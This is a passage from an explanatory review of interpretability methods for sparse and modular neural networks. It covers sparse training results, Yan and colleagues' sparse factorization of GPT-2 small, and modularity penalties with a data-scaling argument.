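| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

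The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. The last column is the safest basis for comparison. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training data, and sparsity raises the share about sixfold. Gao and colleagues' model has the highest share, but it works on code, where simple rules about neighbouring tokens may fit better than they do in ordinary prose.

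Part of the difference comes from effect size. Removing one weight from a dense model changes very little, because many other weights contribute to the same prediction, so the rule for that weight is hard to test. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed the strict test.

The results support sparse training without relying on pruned circuits, but 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in the best model still lack a reliable rule. Some of these weights may have a role that a short rule about nearby tokens cannot express. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes. BIMT's graph does not show when a weight matters, but one could run the same test on a BIMT network's weights.

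### Making a finished model sparse

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, try to get sparse connections without training a new model. They replace a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices:

$$W \approx AB$$

This creates a set of units between the matrix's inputs and outputs. Each unit takes a weighted sum of a few inputs, using weights from A, and passes it to a few outputs, using weights from B. For example, a unit might calculate 2x₁ − x₃, then add three times the result to one output and half of it to another. That unit has four edges, two from inputs and two to outputs.

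The method limits the total number of edges and chooses them to reproduce the matrix's outputs on a sample of text. Yan and colleagues then rank the units by their effect on a task, keep the highest-ranked ones and fix the others at their average values.

Factoring a matrix does not by itself give small circuits. Standard methods can factor a matrix exactly, but their units connect to nearly every input and output. In GPT-2 small, such a unit in the output matrix of an MLP layer would have 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, or 3,840 edges. As a control, Yan and colleagues tried two exact factorizations of this kind, and both needed more edges than the sparse version to reproduce the model's behaviour on a task.

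Their most ambitious test replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small:

| Method | Text used | Nonzero weights in these layers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors | 4.2 million tokens | 26.8 million | 3.90 |
| Sparse factors, then retrained | 20.6 million tokens | 26.8 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse training from scratch | 2.9 billion tokens | 26.8 million | 3.45 |

Small errors in each matrix added up to a high loss, but retraining the nonzero values removed much of it. The retrained model matched one trained from scratch with sparse weights, using less than 1 per cent as much text. On two of four tasks, circuits from the two models were of similar quality. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch hardly hurt its performance or even improved it, so the search had not found the necessary parts. Removing the retrained model's circuits lowered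 its performance on all four tasks.

The comparison overstates the advantage of Yan and colleagues' method. They trained the sparse baseline themselves and left about 32 per cent of its weights nonzero, against 0.1 per cent in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. They also did not make its activations sparse. Gao and colleagues found that greater sparsity gives smaller circuits, so the best of their own models may still be much easier to interpret. The token count also excludes the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2, although researchers studying an existing model do not need to repeat that training.

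Yan and colleagues also applied the method to the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-27B, but they replaced only one of its matrices. The method can handle a matrix from a large model, but nobody has shown that it works for a whole model of that size. The units are also not always easy to interpret. Yan and colleagues examined six units in a circuit for comparing numbers. Four seemed to respond to numbers or quantities, and the other two seemed to respond to grammar and names.

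Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a normal language model's computation can be described as sparsely with its MLP neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to pull apart superposed features. They used this finding to trace circuits through the neurons directly. If the finding holds widely, it weakens the case for training special models, although a circuit with few active neurons can still have many connections between them.

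### Rewarding modules directly

All these language models have few connections, but nothing in their training groups the connections into modules. Rewarding clusters in the loss can produce modules without penalizing distance. Filan and colleagues did this for MLPs in 2021, and also tried initializing the weights in clusters. The networks became more clustered with little drop in accuracy.

Such a reward depends on which groups a connection's two neurons belong to. For example, if two layers of four neurons are divided into two groups, eight of the 16 possible connections are within groups and eight are between them. If the absolute weights within groups add up to 9 and those between groups add up to 1, then 10 per cent of the weight is between groups, and training is meant to lower that share. This reward targets the connections between groups, whereas BIMT rewards locality, which does not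 guarantee separate groups. The user gets a list of groups and can draw each one as a block. Filan and colleagues hoped that this would help engineers understand networks.

Qian and colleagues took another route. After finding that noise could separate a network into modules, they worked out a penalty with the same effect:

$$L_{WA} = \sum (w\,h)^2$$

The sum runs over all connections, where w is a connection's weight and h is the activation of the neuron that sends the signal. The penalty is therefore the total of the squared signals. BIMT penalizes a long connection even when its sending neuron is silent, but here the penalty for that connection would be zero.

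In a linear network, the penalty does not discourage mixing. Suppose two outputs should equal 3 and 1. If two hidden neurons hold 3 and 1 and each feeds one output, the squared signals add up to 9 + 1 = 10. The hidden neurons could instead hold the sum, 4, and the difference, 2. Adding half of each gives 2 + 1 = 3 for the first output, and subtracting half the difference from half the sum gives 2 − 1 = 1 for the second. The squared signals still add up to 4 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 10.

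Qian and colleagues accordingly found no modules in linear networks trained with the corresponding noise. With leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero, the penalty separated four unrelated functions into four pathways. Activation functions that level off for large inputs worked less well. An L2 penalty again produced no modules. An L1 penalty on a small linear network produced sparse connections but no modules.

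The penalty can also show at what stage of a computation variables combine, as BIMT's graphs can for small formulas. In one test, two of the four functions needed a mixture of two inputs. The network mixed them in its first layer and kept four separate pathways afterwards. When the task mixed two of the functions' outputs, the network kept the pathways separate until the last layer.

### How much data it takes to find modules

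As Qian and colleagues then increased the number of inputs, each with its own function to learn, the amount of data needed before modules appeared grew exponentially.

To separate the pathways, the network has to learn that each output has zero slope with respect to every input it is not paired with. For example, the first output does not change when the second input changes. With D inputs, estimating all the slopes at one point takes at least about D nearby examples, and more if the function curves. The examples must be close together in every input at once, so the curse of dimensionality applies here too.

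If each input has a range L and "nearby" means within a distance Δ, a small region contains only a fraction (Δ/L)^D of the data. The total number of examples needed is therefore about

$$N \approx \beta D\left(\frac{L}{\Delta}\right)^D$$

where β allows for the extra examples that curvature requires. If β is 2 and Δ is a quarter of the range, the formula gives:

| Inputs | Examples needed |
|---|---|
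| 2 | 64 |
| 4 | 2,048 |
| 8 | about 1 million |
| 16 | about 137 billion |

A network that already had the right pathways would avoid this growth. Each pathway would learn a function of one input, and every example would provide data for all the pathways.

The result suggests that BIMT could have the same problem, since it also relies on modules emerging during training. Liu and colleagues' formulas had at most four inputs, too few for exponential growth to become a serious problem. But Qian and colleagues tested their own penalty, not one on connection length, and their argument assumes that a network estimates slopes separately in each small region. A method could need far less data if it combined evidence from the whole range, for example by averaging over the other inputs to test whether one input affects an output. BIMT's preference for few connections may help in a similar way, but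 settling this would require an experiment that progressively increases the number of inputs.

Designers can instead build the modules in from the start. Qian and colleagues trained networks on a bell-shaped function of two inputs, using only examples in which both inputs had the same sign. A network with a separate pathway for each input usually learned the whole function, including the regions where the signs differed. Fully connected networks fitted the training regions but did much worse elsewhere. Building in such pathways requires knowing in advance which inputs belong together. Even with separate pathways, in two or three of 20 runs the network learned a different function that fitted the training data equally well but had a ridge through the opposite-sign regions.
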